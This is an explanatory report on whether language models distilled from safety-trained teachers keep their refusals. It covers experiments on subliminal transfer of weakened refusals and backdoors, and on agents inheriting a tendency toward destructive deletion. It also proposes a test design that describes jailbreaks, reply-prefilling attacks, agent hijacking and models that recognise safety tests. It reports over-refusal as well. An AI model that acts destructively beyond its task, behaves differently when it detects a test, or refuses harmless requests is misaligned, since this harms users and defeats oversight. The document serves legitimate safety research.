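The case closest to a trained refusal involves censorship. In Conmy's experiment, a Qwen model that denies documented facts about topics such as Tiananmen taught a small Llama model, whose rate of denying such facts rose from about 1 percent to about 35 percent. This happened even though Conmy had removed the only 4 of the 20,000 training examples that touched on topics sensitive in China. When Conmy instead added 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model, the rate fell to about 5 percent, so the explicit examples outweighed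 what the student had learned indirectly.

Nobody knows exactly what carried these traits. Conmy suggests that more general political content may explain the censorship result. Feng and colleagues note that in a related experiment, supposedly filtered text still contained subtle cues that people and AI judges could often spot. A rival's model may therefore inherit some of the teacher's attitudes from harmless answers, but it would be hard to predict which ones.

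### How far weakened refusals transfer

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, by Uwe König and colleagues, measures this kind of transfer for refusals. The researchers compared a model's activations on 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing. They then subtracted an adjustable amount of that direction as the model wrote, which made it refuse less.

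The weakened teacher then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and so did the same model without the change. The researchers discarded garbled answers and kept only prompts that both versions had answered properly. One student trained on the normal teacher's answers, as a control, and others on answers from teachers weakened to different degrees. All of them started from the same model as their teacher. GPT-4.1 then judged their replies to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The transfer ratio is the share of the teacher's added weakness that the student acquired:

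transfer ratio = (student's attack success rate − control student's) / (weakened teacher's − normal teacher's)

| Amount subtracted | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | about 0 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
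| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

With the most weakened Qwen teacher, for example, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61. The Llama student kept its refusals until its teacher had lost nearly all of its own, while the Qwen student lost some at every level in the table. König and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 has stronger safety training, but they didn't test this.

The control students make it unlikely that training on harmless answers alone caused the damage. But no control teacher had its activations changed at random, so general disruption may explain part of the effect. The most weakened Llama teacher also produced garbled text 19 percent of the time, which makes its ratio of 0.32 less reliable than Qwen's figures. Since the answers were ordinary English, a weakened teacher may also have sounded more compliant in ways that a student could copy directly.

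The experiment shows that a student can inherit its teacher's loss of refusals when both start from the same model. The disputed cases are almost the reverse, because Claude's refusals are intact and its alleged copies start from other models.

### Unsafe actions that pass a filter

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* that an agent's unsafe habits can also reach a student trained on filtered data. They trained a Llama model on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, until it usually deleted things. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks such as listing files. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest. The student started from the same Llama model.

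The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where the agent could either destroy something or take a milder step. Three students trained in the same way chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. Their individual rates varied widely, at 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 percent.

Some of the increase came from the teacher's short, single-action plans rather than its bias toward deletion. A student that learns to act at once will sometimes choose a destructive action. To measure this effect, the researchers trained another teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced each destructive action with a reversible one. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9 percent of trials.

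The researchers then let the agents look things up before acting and carried out their tool calls in a simulated environment. The student of the deletion-prone teacher acted destructively first 24.9 percent of the time, 20.0 points more than the control student. About a third of its sessions ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11 percent for the control student and 6 percent for the original model. The 20.0-point difference is better evidence of an inherited trait than the 34.3, because comparing with the control student removes the effect of format.

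A second filter, a language model that checked the remaining plans for any hint of destruction, removed only one of 1,200, and students trained on the rest were no safer. The first filter may have passed on some information, because it removed between 39 and 84 percent of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but almost none of the control teacher's, leaving a different mix of tasks. Dang and colleagues couldn't determine what carried the trait.

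They also trained Qwen students on the Llama teacher's plans, which is closer to a rival's situation. These students chose destruction first in 25.5 percent of trials, 9.3 percentage points more often than the original Qwen model. But one of the three students chose it first much less often than the original, and there was no matching Qwen control, so the format of the plans could explain the whole increase. In every pairing, the students mostly obeyed when a prompt explicitly forbade destruction, so the preference they inherited mainly affected unclear cases.

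### Benchmark knowledge and triggered refusals

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared a broad trait with a narrow one. For the broad trait, they trained teachers on questions from two science tests, the very difficult GPQA and the school-level ARC-Challenge. For the narrow one, they gave teachers a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a trigger sets off. These teachers refused nearly every time the prompt contained certain words or numbers, and answered normally otherwise.

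Students then trained on the teachers' number lists or on their answers to 3,000 general questions from a public collection called Dolly. In each case some students saw only the text, while others used logit distillation. None of the training data contained test questions or examples of triggered refusal. The table gives averages for four Qwen and Gemma students, with the most effective trigger:

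| Student's training | GPQA score | ARC-Challenge score | Refusals when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 26.3% | 72.7% | 0.8% |
| number lists, text only | 29.4% | 75.1% | 1.1% |
| number lists, with probabilities | 28.2% | 74.7% | 5.0% |
| Dolly answers, text only | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.1% |
| Dolly answers, with probabilities | 31.1% | 75.2% | 57.5% |

Students trained on the teacher's text did about as well on knowledge tests as students trained on its probabilities, but they hardly picked up the triggered refusal. One Gemma student trained with probabilities and Dolly answers refused 85.5 percent of triggered prompts. The most effective trigger used words common in the Dolly data, such as "name" and "many". The teacher may have given refusal a slightly higher probability around those words without this showing in its written answers.

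The evidence on test knowledge is less solid than the table suggests. Most results come from a single training run. As a control, the researchers trained the smallest Qwen student on text from a teacher that had not studied the tests. On GPQA, number lists from this control teacher raised the student's score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for lists from the teacher that had studied them, a difference of three questions out of 198. Dolly answers gave a clearer result, with no gain from the control teacher and 5.1 points from the other. ARC-Challenge is the better test, because its teacher hadn't seen the questions used for scoring. The student scored 8 to 9 points higher there with text from that teacher than with text from the control.

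### What this implies for ordinary refusals

The teacher gives ordinary refusals, like triggered ones, only on certain prompts. The result from Mansurov and colleagues is therefore a reason to expect that a student trained on Claude's answers to mathematics and programming questions won't learn many of Claude's refusals.

The backdoor result doesn't rule out refusals passing through text. If the distiller's prompts include dangerous requests, Claude's refusals will appear in the answers and the student will train on them directly. Ordinary refusals are also much broader than a backdoor, which ties a few arbitrary words to one response and should leave all other answers unchanged. Safety training covers a whole class of requests and can also affect warnings and omissions in borderline answers. Weakened refusals can transfer through harmless text, which suggests that a general willingness to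 refuse can behave like a broad trait, at least between copies of the same model.

The result may not be general, even for backdoors. Dang and colleagues also found that students didn't inherit a habit of deletion that was set off by a trigger, although their teacher had learned it only weakly. But in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) did transfer a backdoor through subliminal learning, and they report that such transfer is sensitive to the exact setup.

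The result also doesn't mean that a student will comply with dangerous requests. Most students already refuse such requests before distillation, and the backdoor experiments didn't test whether distillation weakens those refusals.

### A theoretical model of inheritance

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, use equations from statistical physics to predict how helpfulness and refusals pass to a student together. They sort all requests into ordinary and dangerous ones, and all replies into answers and refusals. Reliability, R, is the probability that the model answers an ordinary request. Safety, S, is the probability that it refuses a dangerous one. In their model the two obey

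ln(R / (1 − R)) + ln(S / (1 − S)) = K

where K measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of ordinary requests and refuses 90 percent of dangerous ones. The odds are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1, so K = ln(19 × 9) ≈ 5.1. If its developer makes it more cautious without improving its judgment, K stays the same. To refuse 99 percent of dangerous requests, it would then have to refuse about 37 percent of ordinary ones as well. Only a higher K improves both.

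Distillation changes K according to how differently the teacher treats the two kinds of request:

student's new K = student's old K + teacher's push toward answering ordinary requests − teacher's push toward answering dangerous ones

If the teacher usually refuses dangerous requests, the second push is negative, which raises the student's K. A teacher that answers all requests equally readily adds nothing to K, however good its answers are. If each student then teaches a much smaller one, the model predicts that K will shrink to zero over the generations, and the last student will be as likely to answer a dangerous request as an ordinary one.

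The evidence concerns only the first equation. Du and colleagues took published results for a language model whose tendency to refuse can be turned up or down, and calculated K at each setting. K stayed close to 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar pattern in a second dataset and proved that the sum in the equation can't exceed a limit set by how differently the model represents the two kinds of request internally. Neither dataset involved distillation, so the predictions about students remain untested.

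The model also treats ordinary and dangerous requests separately, so it leaves out the effect that training on ordinary requests can have on how the student responds to dangerous ones. Experiments by König and colleagues show that this effect occurs, and it is the problem that matters most in the disputed cases.

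## What experiments show about refusals after distillation

Several research teams have found that training on harmless requests can weaken refusals in student models that already had safety training. If the student had no safety training, distillation may instead add some of the teacher's caution.

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA, a Meta model without safety training, produced less toxic text the more it was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Most of these answers came from conversations that users had posted online. To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the trained model openings that tend to lead to offensive text and used software to score its continuations.

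The researchers concluded that the student had learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. But they measured offensive language rather than refusals, and the student also copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained student did so 81 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the original LLaMA. A polite tone alone would lower a toxicity score, so the result is weak evidence that a student will refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

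### Harmless data with and without a chat template

Budathoki and colleagues tested refusals directly in students that already had safety training. They paired a larger teacher with a smaller student from each of three model families: Llama (8 billion and 3 billion weights), Gemma (9 billion and 2 billion) and Qwen (7 billion and 3 billion). Each student trained on 11,435 harmless examples from the Dolly dataset, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. Half of the training loss came from the teacher's probabilities and half from Dolly's reference answers.

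The researchers distilled each student twice from the same data, once with the examples in the chat template of the student's model family and once in plain text with headings for the instruction and the response. They then ran the safety tests on both versions in the chat template, the format in which a deployed chatbot receives requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Student | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
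|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 2.98 | 7.25 | 26.72 | 12.18 |
| Llama, plain text | 3.07 | 6.00 | 27.36 | 29.81 |
| Llama, chat template | 4.99 | 8.75 | 30.86 | 39.75 |
| Gemma, before | 0.00 | 1.50 | 16.04 | 11.56 |
| Gemma, plain text | 0.00 | 1.50 | 19.18 | 14.25 |
| Gemma, chat template | 4.00 | 6.50 | 51.36 | 19.56 |
| Qwen, before | 0.00 | 2.75 | 36.29 | 17.69 |
| Qwen, plain text | 1.06 | 3.25 | 34.93 | 17.81 |
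| Qwen, chat template | 5.87 | 11.00 | 40.99 | 30.81 |

With the chat template, all twelve rates rose. The median rise was about 5 points, so Gemma's 35-point rise on SORRY-Bench and Llama's 28-point rise on HarmBench are extreme cases. With plain text, eleven of the twelve rates changed by about 3 points or less.

The exception is Llama's 29.81 percent on HarmBench, which looks like an outlier and which the paper doesn't explain. When the researchers repeated the plain-text distillation with two other versions of the loss, Llama scored 12.56 and 12.50. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same plain text gave 12.19. The chat-template figure of 39.75 may also be high, since the other losses gave 26.63 and 26.38. Those are still more than twice the original rate, so the template effect also appears with the other losses.

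Plain-text students also learned less. On a measure of how closely answers match reference answers, Gemma rose from 22.35 to 30.18 with the chat template but only to 23.63 with plain text. Plain text may preserve refusals only because it changes the student's behavior less. Budathoki and colleagues reply that the plain-text Llama student followed instructions less well than a fine-tuned one but complied with more harmful requests, 29.81 percent against 22.50. That reply fails if the plain-text student's true figure is nearer 12.5 percent, because it would then have complied with fewer harmful requests than the fine-tuned one.

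Another of their tests suggests that training on plain text partly moves the damage to plain-text requests, which the main tests didn't use. When the harmful requests were in plain text, the SORRY-Bench rate for Llama was 50.61 percent in the plain-text student and 35.15 percent in the original model. The corresponding rates were 40.99 and 19.92 percent for Gemma, and 57.65 and 44.92 percent for Qwen. The HarmBench results were less consistent, with a large rise for Gemma, a smaller one for Qwen and a slight fall for Llama. Damage in this format matters little for a hosted chatbot, whose operator applies the chat template to every request, but anyone who downloads a student's weights can choose the format.

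### Whose format matters

In logit distillation, the teacher also reads each example, and it may see a different format from the student. Budathoki and colleagues tested all four combinations of teacher and student formats on Llama and Gemma, and concluded that the student's format is the main cause of the loss of safety training.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama SORRY-Bench | Llama HarmBench | Gemma SORRY-Bench | Gemma HarmBench |
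|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before distillation | – | 26.72 | 12.18 | 16.04 | 11.56 |
| plain text | chat | 26.36 | 11.44 | 16.90 | 12.50 |
| chat | plain text | 28.33 | 13.44 | 18.33 | 12.75 |
| plain text | plain text | 27.36 | 29.81 | 19.18 | 14.25 |
| chat | chat | 30.86 | 39.75 | 51.36 | 19.56 |

These figures don't support that conclusion well. When only the student used the chat template, its rates rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points. That is slightly worse than when only the teacher used it, but far less than the rises of 28 and 35 points when both did. If the student's format were the main cause, most of the loss should have appeared whichever format the teacher used. The paper also says that matching chat templates are the primary source of the loss, which fits the data much better.

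The comparison with fine-tuning is even harder to reconcile with the claim about the student's format. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose to 53.18 percent when it trained in the chat template on Dolly's answers without a teacher. Adding a teacher with plain-text input lowered the rate to 18.33 percent. Either that teacher's probabilities kept the student close to its original behavior, or the two halves of the loss conflicted and the student learned little. A measure of usefulness for the mixed-format students would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't give one alongside the safety results.

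The teachers may also have contributed to the students' loss of refusals. The main text describes them as standard safety-trained models, but an appendix describes them as fine-tuned and lists usefulness scores far above those of the unmodified Llama and Gemma teachers. Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly in the chat template raised the larger Gemma model's own SORRY-Bench rate from 12.05 to 46.36 percent. If the Gemma student learned from a teacher fine-tuned this way, it could have inherited some of its loss of refusals.

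### How much of the loss is peculiar to distillation

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, even with no teacher involved. To control for this, Budathoki and colleagues trained the same students on Dolly's reference answers alone. The table compares this fine-tuning with distillation, both with the chat template.

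| Student and test | Before | Fine-tuned | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 28.71 | 30.86 |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.18 | 22.50 | 39.75 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 53.18 | 51.36 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.56 | 13.25 | 19.56 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 41.67 | 40.99 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.69 | 31.94 | 30.81 |

Distillation did more damage than fine-tuning in three of the six comparisons and less in the other three. The extra damage was large only for Llama on HarmBench, where the gap was 17 points, and it shrinks to about 4 with the other two loss functions. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from further training on harmless examples, with or without a teacher model. (The table leaves out AdvBench and JailbreakBench because the paper seems to give some of their fine-tuning results as fractions instead of percentages.)

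The fine-tuned models were trained on text alone, as in black-box distillation. Their training is therefore closer to the disputed cases than that of the distilled models, which makes the result more relevant than it first appears. However, the answers they were trained on came from Dolly rather than from a model such as Claude.

How many refusals a student model loses probably depends partly on where its training answers come from. König and colleagues' control students lost few refusals, perhaps because they were trained on answers from the same model they started from, which were already in their own style. The original safety training may also matter. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines whether similarity between the data used for safety training and the data used afterward is a cause.

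Training on a teacher's probabilities might damage safety more than training on its text alone. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an anonymous conference submission that found about 50 percent more degradation from logit distillation than from black-box distillation. If the result holds up, it should concern providers that distill their own models more than outsiders, who get only text.

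### The shift in the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues also looked for the loss inside the students. Earlier work by Andy Arditi and colleagues had found that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its activations. To estimate that direction, Budathoki and colleagues averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and over harmless ones from Dolly, then subtracted:

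refusal direction = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of that difference

The researchers compared the direction before and after distillation using two measures. Cosine similarity is 1 if the direction hasn't turned and 0 if it has turned by a right angle. The projection gap is how far apart the two averages lie along the direction, which equals the distance between them because the direction points from one to the other.

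Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (4, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), so the gap is 3 and the direction is (1, 0). If distillation moves the harmful average to (2.2, 2.6) and leaves the harmless average unchanged, the difference becomes (1.2, 1.6). The gap falls to 2, and the direction becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original direction.

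| Student | Similarity, plain text | Similarity, chat | Gap before | Gap, plain text | Gap, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.99 | 0.53 | 368.78 | 355.76 | 175.60 |
| Llama | 0.97 | 0.75 | 20.38 | 20.87 | 18.48 |
| Qwen | 0.99 | 0.54 | 118.45 | 110.69 | 83.21 |

With the chat template, the direction turned by about 58 degrees in Gemma, 57 in Qwen and 41 in Llama. With plain text, it hardly moved. This matches the overall pattern of the safety tests. The plain-text Llama student's direction and gap barely changed, which is one more reason to doubt its figure of 29.81 percent.

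However, the size of the shift doesn't predict the size of the loss. Qwen's direction turned as far as Gemma's, but its SORRY-Bench rate rose by 5 points and Gemma's by 35. The measurement also has a weakness, because the harmless prompts came from Dolly, the collection the students had trained on. If a student processes Dolly questions differently after training, its direction would turn even if its response to harmful prompts had stayed the same.

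Changing the refusal direction and measuring the effect is a better test of cause. On 40 SORRY-Bench prompts, removing the direction from the chat-template students raised the attack success rate from 25 to 62.5 percent for Gemma and from 20 to 55 percent for Qwen. So distillation had weakened refusal in these two students without destroying the mechanism behind it. Llama's result is unusable because its answers were incoherent. Adding the original direction to the plain-text students lowered their attack success rates to 5 percent or less.

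The researchers did not report adding the original direction to the chat-template students, which had lost the most. That experiment would show whether the turned direction caused the loss or only accompanied it. The 40 prompts were also unrepresentative, because the chat-template Gemma student complied with 25 percent of them but 51 percent of the full benchmark.

### Training on a teacher's replies to harmful requests

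Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether training on a teacher's responses to harmful requests preserves a student's refusals, which harmless data may weaken. They sent about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from XSafety, a safety benchmark, to OpenAI's closed model o1-mini. They then trained three students that already had safety training on its replies, and tested them on 3,150 harmful prompts from a different benchmark, MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge.

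All three student models had higher attack success rates after distillation, although o1-mini's own rate was only 3.1 percent. In another run, the researchers kept only the replies that a language model had classified as simple refusals.

| Student | Before | All replies | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
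| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's rise was not statistically significant, and its rate fell by 2 or 3 points in Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese, as Qwen's did in Arabic. The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted across repeated training runs. Three larger students with 12 to 14 billion weights also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

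The researchers blame what they call boundary replies, which made up a third of the training data. In these, o1-mini engaged with a sensitive request without doing harm, for example by discussing a controversial piece of history or carefully handling an unsafe role-play. A capable model can judge how far to go with such a request, but a student model that sees only the finished answer may learn that engaging with dangerous subjects is normal. Safe-completions, the approach OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, would produce many more answers of this kind.

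Training on simple refusals alone reversed the loss for Llama and Qwen and more than halved it for Gemma, which supports this explanation. But it also cut the training set by over 40 percent, and there was no control set of the same size that included boundary replies to separate the two effects. A student model trained only on refusals might also start refusing harmless questions. The only check on ordinary ability was a school mathematics test, on which all three students scored lower than before, regardless of which replies they had trained on.

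Reasoning traces can cause similar problems. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that attacks still succeeded at a high rate after students trained on a teacher's unfiltered reasoning about safety. In some traces, the teacher wavered over whether to help with a harmful request or mentioned dangerous details before refusing. In others, it reasoned that it should refuse and then answered anyway.

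Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help either. Hasan used 5,000 prompts, including 600 on safety-sensitive subjects, and raised the number of teacher answers from 500 to 4,000. The similarity in meaning between the Qwen student's answers and the teacher's rose from 0.834 to 0.863, but the two models' agreement on when to refuse or answer cautiously rose only slightly, from 86.1 to 87.6 percent.

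### Students closer to the disputed cases

The copies that Anthropic complains about would have been trained on a closed model's outputs and built on the accused lab's own base model. Gudibande and colleagues' experiment fits that description, but it used answers from early ChatGPT and measured only toxicity. Other studies partly match the disputed cases and measure harmful answers more directly.

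DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 are comparable in scale. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* describes two of them, which DeepSeek made by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples from R1. R1 had received safety training on 106,000 labeled prompts, but DeepSeek documented no safety training for the distilled models. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a distilled R1 model less safe than the original model in all of its safety tests.

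Results in Chinese were more mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared six R1 students with the safety-trained "Instruct" versions of the same Llama and Qwen models. Four students refused a smaller share of risky questions than their counterparts, one refused the same share and one refused a larger share. Yet four of the six also gave harmful answers less often. The student with seven billion weights, for instance, refused 60.5 percent of the questions and gave harmful answers to 3.0 percent, while its counterpart refused 64.2 percent and gave harmful answers to 7.1 percent. A student can evidently refuse less often and still give fewer harmful answers, if it answers risky questions more carefully.

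The meaning of these figures depends on which models the students started from. Zhang, Lei and colleagues treat the Instruct models as the starting points, and so attribute any difference to distillation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* names versions without "Instruct", which would not have had the Instruct models' safety training. If that is right, the figures compare two ways of further training the same base model. The Llama student with eight billion weights refused 59.4 percent of the risky questions, and Meta's own safety-trained version refused 60.7 percent. R1's answers would then have taught the student to refuse about as often as Meta's safety training did, so distillation would have increased refusals rather than reduced them.

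The evidence on reasoning data matches the Dolly results for students that clearly had safety training. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds open training sets for reasoning models, found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on reasoning traces weakened their existing refusals. The students that reasoned better also tended to be less safe.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained an untuned Llama 3 model on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron, an openly available medical model. The resulting student model gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 46 percent for the original Llama and 66 percent for Meditron. On 5,000 machine-written variants of the prompts, the gap was smaller, at 65 percent for the student and 48 percent for the original Llama.

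This is weak evidence that distillation removes safeguards. The teacher, Meditron, was unsafe on two thirds of the 50 prompts, so it had few safeguards for the student to copy. The paper also reports that Meditron failed to refuse only 14 percent of the prompts, which is hard to reconcile with unsafe answers to 66 percent. A model not trained to answer questions often produces text too unhelpful to count as harmful. Teaching it to answer medical questions would make it more dangerous whoever wrote the training answers, and Jahan and Sun did not train a control student on answers written by people.

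## Testing whether a distilled model kept its safeguards

Anthropic published no refusal tests of any model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax to support its claim that illicit copies are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. Anyone who can query a suspected copy can check whether it answers dangerous requests. Showing that it does so because it was distilled is much harder, because a model can also be unsafe if its developer did too little safety training.

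Ordinary benchmark scores don't show whether a distilled model kept its safeguards. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, criticizes the common assumption that a student that matches its teacher's score on the main task has kept the teacher's other abilities. Wang cites a study of distilled programming models in which accuracy scores missed behavioral discrepancies of up to 62 percent. A test of safeguards has to measure refusals directly and in more than one model.

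### Four models to compare

A tester who wants to know what distillation did needs attack success rates from four models:

- the teacher
- the base, which is the model the student started from
- the student
- a control, which is another copy of the base, trained on the same prompts but with answers from people or a different model

Subtracting the teacher's rate from the student's shows whether the copy is less safe than the original, which is what Anthropic claims. The gap between student and base shows what the distiller's training changed. The control divides that change into two parts:

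student − base = (control − base) + (student − control)

The first bracketed term is the effect of training on these prompts, regardless of where the answers come from. The rest is the effect of this teacher's answers. The invented attack success rates below show why the base matters so much.

| Model | If the base had safety training | If the base had none |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4% | 4% |
| Base | 10% | 70% |
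| Control | 25% | 60% |
| Student | 30% | 35% |

With a safety-trained base, the student's rate is 20 points above its base's. The control's rate is 15 points above the base's, so most of the damage would have happened without the teacher. With an untrained base, the student is 31 points worse than its teacher but 35 points better than its base, and the teacher's answers account for 25 points of the improvement. This student had no safety training to lose, but it didn't learn all of the teacher's refusals. Someone who tested only the two students would find them about equally unsafe and miss that distillation made the first less safe than its base and the second safer.

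Having permission to train on Claude's answers makes no difference to any of these numbers, because a licensed customer's student model and an illicit one would be affected in the same way if both trained on the same data.

The comparison has some practical difficulties. A base model without chat training can look safer than it is, as Jahan and Sun's untuned Llama model may have. The control's answers should match the teacher's in length and correctness, or the tester will also measure those differences. Training runs vary, as Dang and colleagues' three student models did, so one student and one control aren't enough. An outsider usually can't train the control, because only the distiller has the prompts.

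### What to ask the models

The test should start with direct harmful requests, including requests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, since Anthropic names those dangers. Counting compliant answers isn't quite enough, because some help an attacker more than others. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* used an automated grader to score, from 0 to 5, how skillfully models manipulated a victim in simulated phishing conversations. Llama 3.3 scored 1.61, a student that DeepSeek built on it scored 1.96, and the teacher, R1, scored 2.89.

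The next step is to test the model with jailbreaks, and the result can depend on which ones the tester uses. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models with 56 jailbreak techniques and several other attacks. In the most effective of the other attacks, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply, so that the model continues a reply that begins by agreeing to help. This raised the attack success rate of one ByteDance model from 0.6 to 96.5 percent. Anyone with a model's weights can use this attack, and some providers' services also allow it.

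The test also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. XSTest, a standard set, has 250 of them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a small model distilled from R1 with two versions of it that had received extra safety training. When the models only had to find a harmful request in a text, both versions refused every time, while the original handled 72 percent of the requests safely. But needless refusals on XSTest rose from 1.6 percent in the original to 41.2 percent in one version and 36.4 percent in the other.

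A model can also become too cautious and too careless at the same time. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with versions trained on reasoning traces. On simple moral questions, the refusal rate rose from 0.5 to 82.7 percent. On prompts that tend to elicit offensive text, the average toxicity score rose from 17.7 to 41.9 percent.

Tests need to cover several languages because training can affect a model differently in each, as it can with censorship. In a December 2025 evaluation, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English.

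Agents need their own tests because they can do harm by acting as well as by answering. CAISI has used AgentDojo, which gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. The tester hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, an attack called agent hijacking, and records whether the agent follows them. This measures whether an attacker can turn the agent against its user, so the tester should separately check how the agent responds when the user makes a harmful request.

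People then have to check the automated judge. Li and colleagues had their judge classify each response nine times and took the majority verdict. If a judge were wrong at random 20 percent of the time, nine votes would reduce its errors to about 2 percent. Voting doesn't help if the judge consistently misclassifies responses written in a certain style, because it will make the same mistake nine times. Human reviewers should read a random sample of verdicts for each of the four models, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

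Testers must also decide whether to judge the reasoning trace. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the final answer was harmful, while Kini and colleagues judged only the final answer. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, a model distilled from R1 gave unsafe final answers to 54.0 percent of one set of harmful requests and produced unsafe traces for 59.6 percent.

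Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its measured attack success rate will be too low. Comparing it with a base model that doesn't recognize tests could then hide a real loss of safeguards.

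### How many requests are enough

Suppose a student complies with 30 of 100 harmful requests. Another 100 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. The usual 95 percent range for the true rate p, estimated from n requests, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the square root is √(0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.046, and 1.96 times that is 0.09. The range is therefore about 21 to 39 percent.

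Differences between models are even less certain, because both rates have sampling errors. If the base complied with 20 of 100 requests, the 10-point difference has a margin of about 12 points either way, so distillation may have had no effect. With 1,000 requests per model, the margin falls to about 4 points. Sending both models the same requests and comparing their responses to each one usually narrows it further.

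Some well-known results come from very small samples. Zhang, Lei and colleagues recount that a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 on 50 harmful prompts and reported an attack success rate of 100 percent. The margin-of-error formula fails at 100 percent because it gives a margin of zero. An exact calculation gives a range of about 93 to 100 percent, so the sample was large enough to show that R1 was very vulnerable to the attacks in that test, but far too small to show a 5-point difference between R1 and another model.

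These ranges account only for chance in which requests the tester picked, not for a biased judge, an unrepresentative benchmark or an unusual training run.

### DeepSeek's R1 students

DeepSeek distilled its six R1 student models from its own model, so their origin is undisputed. This makes them the best released models for such a comparison, although nobody has published a matching control.

DeepSeek's model card lists the model each student started from. Only the largest student, with 70 billion weights, started from a safety-trained chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The other five started from versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 without "Instruct" in their names. Therefore, only the largest student can be compared with its starting model to see whether it lost safeguards.

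*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* provides one. The table shows its results converted to the share of unsafe outcomes, so lower numbers are safer throughout.

| Test (number of cases) | Llama 3.3 base | R1 student | R1 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies (5,694) | 47.1% | 54.0% | 48.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks (377) | 72.9% | 77.7% | 92.6% |
| Misuse of a tool for running code (500) | 29.6% | 56.8% | 50.4% |
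| Phishing conversations (200) | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt injection (251) | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
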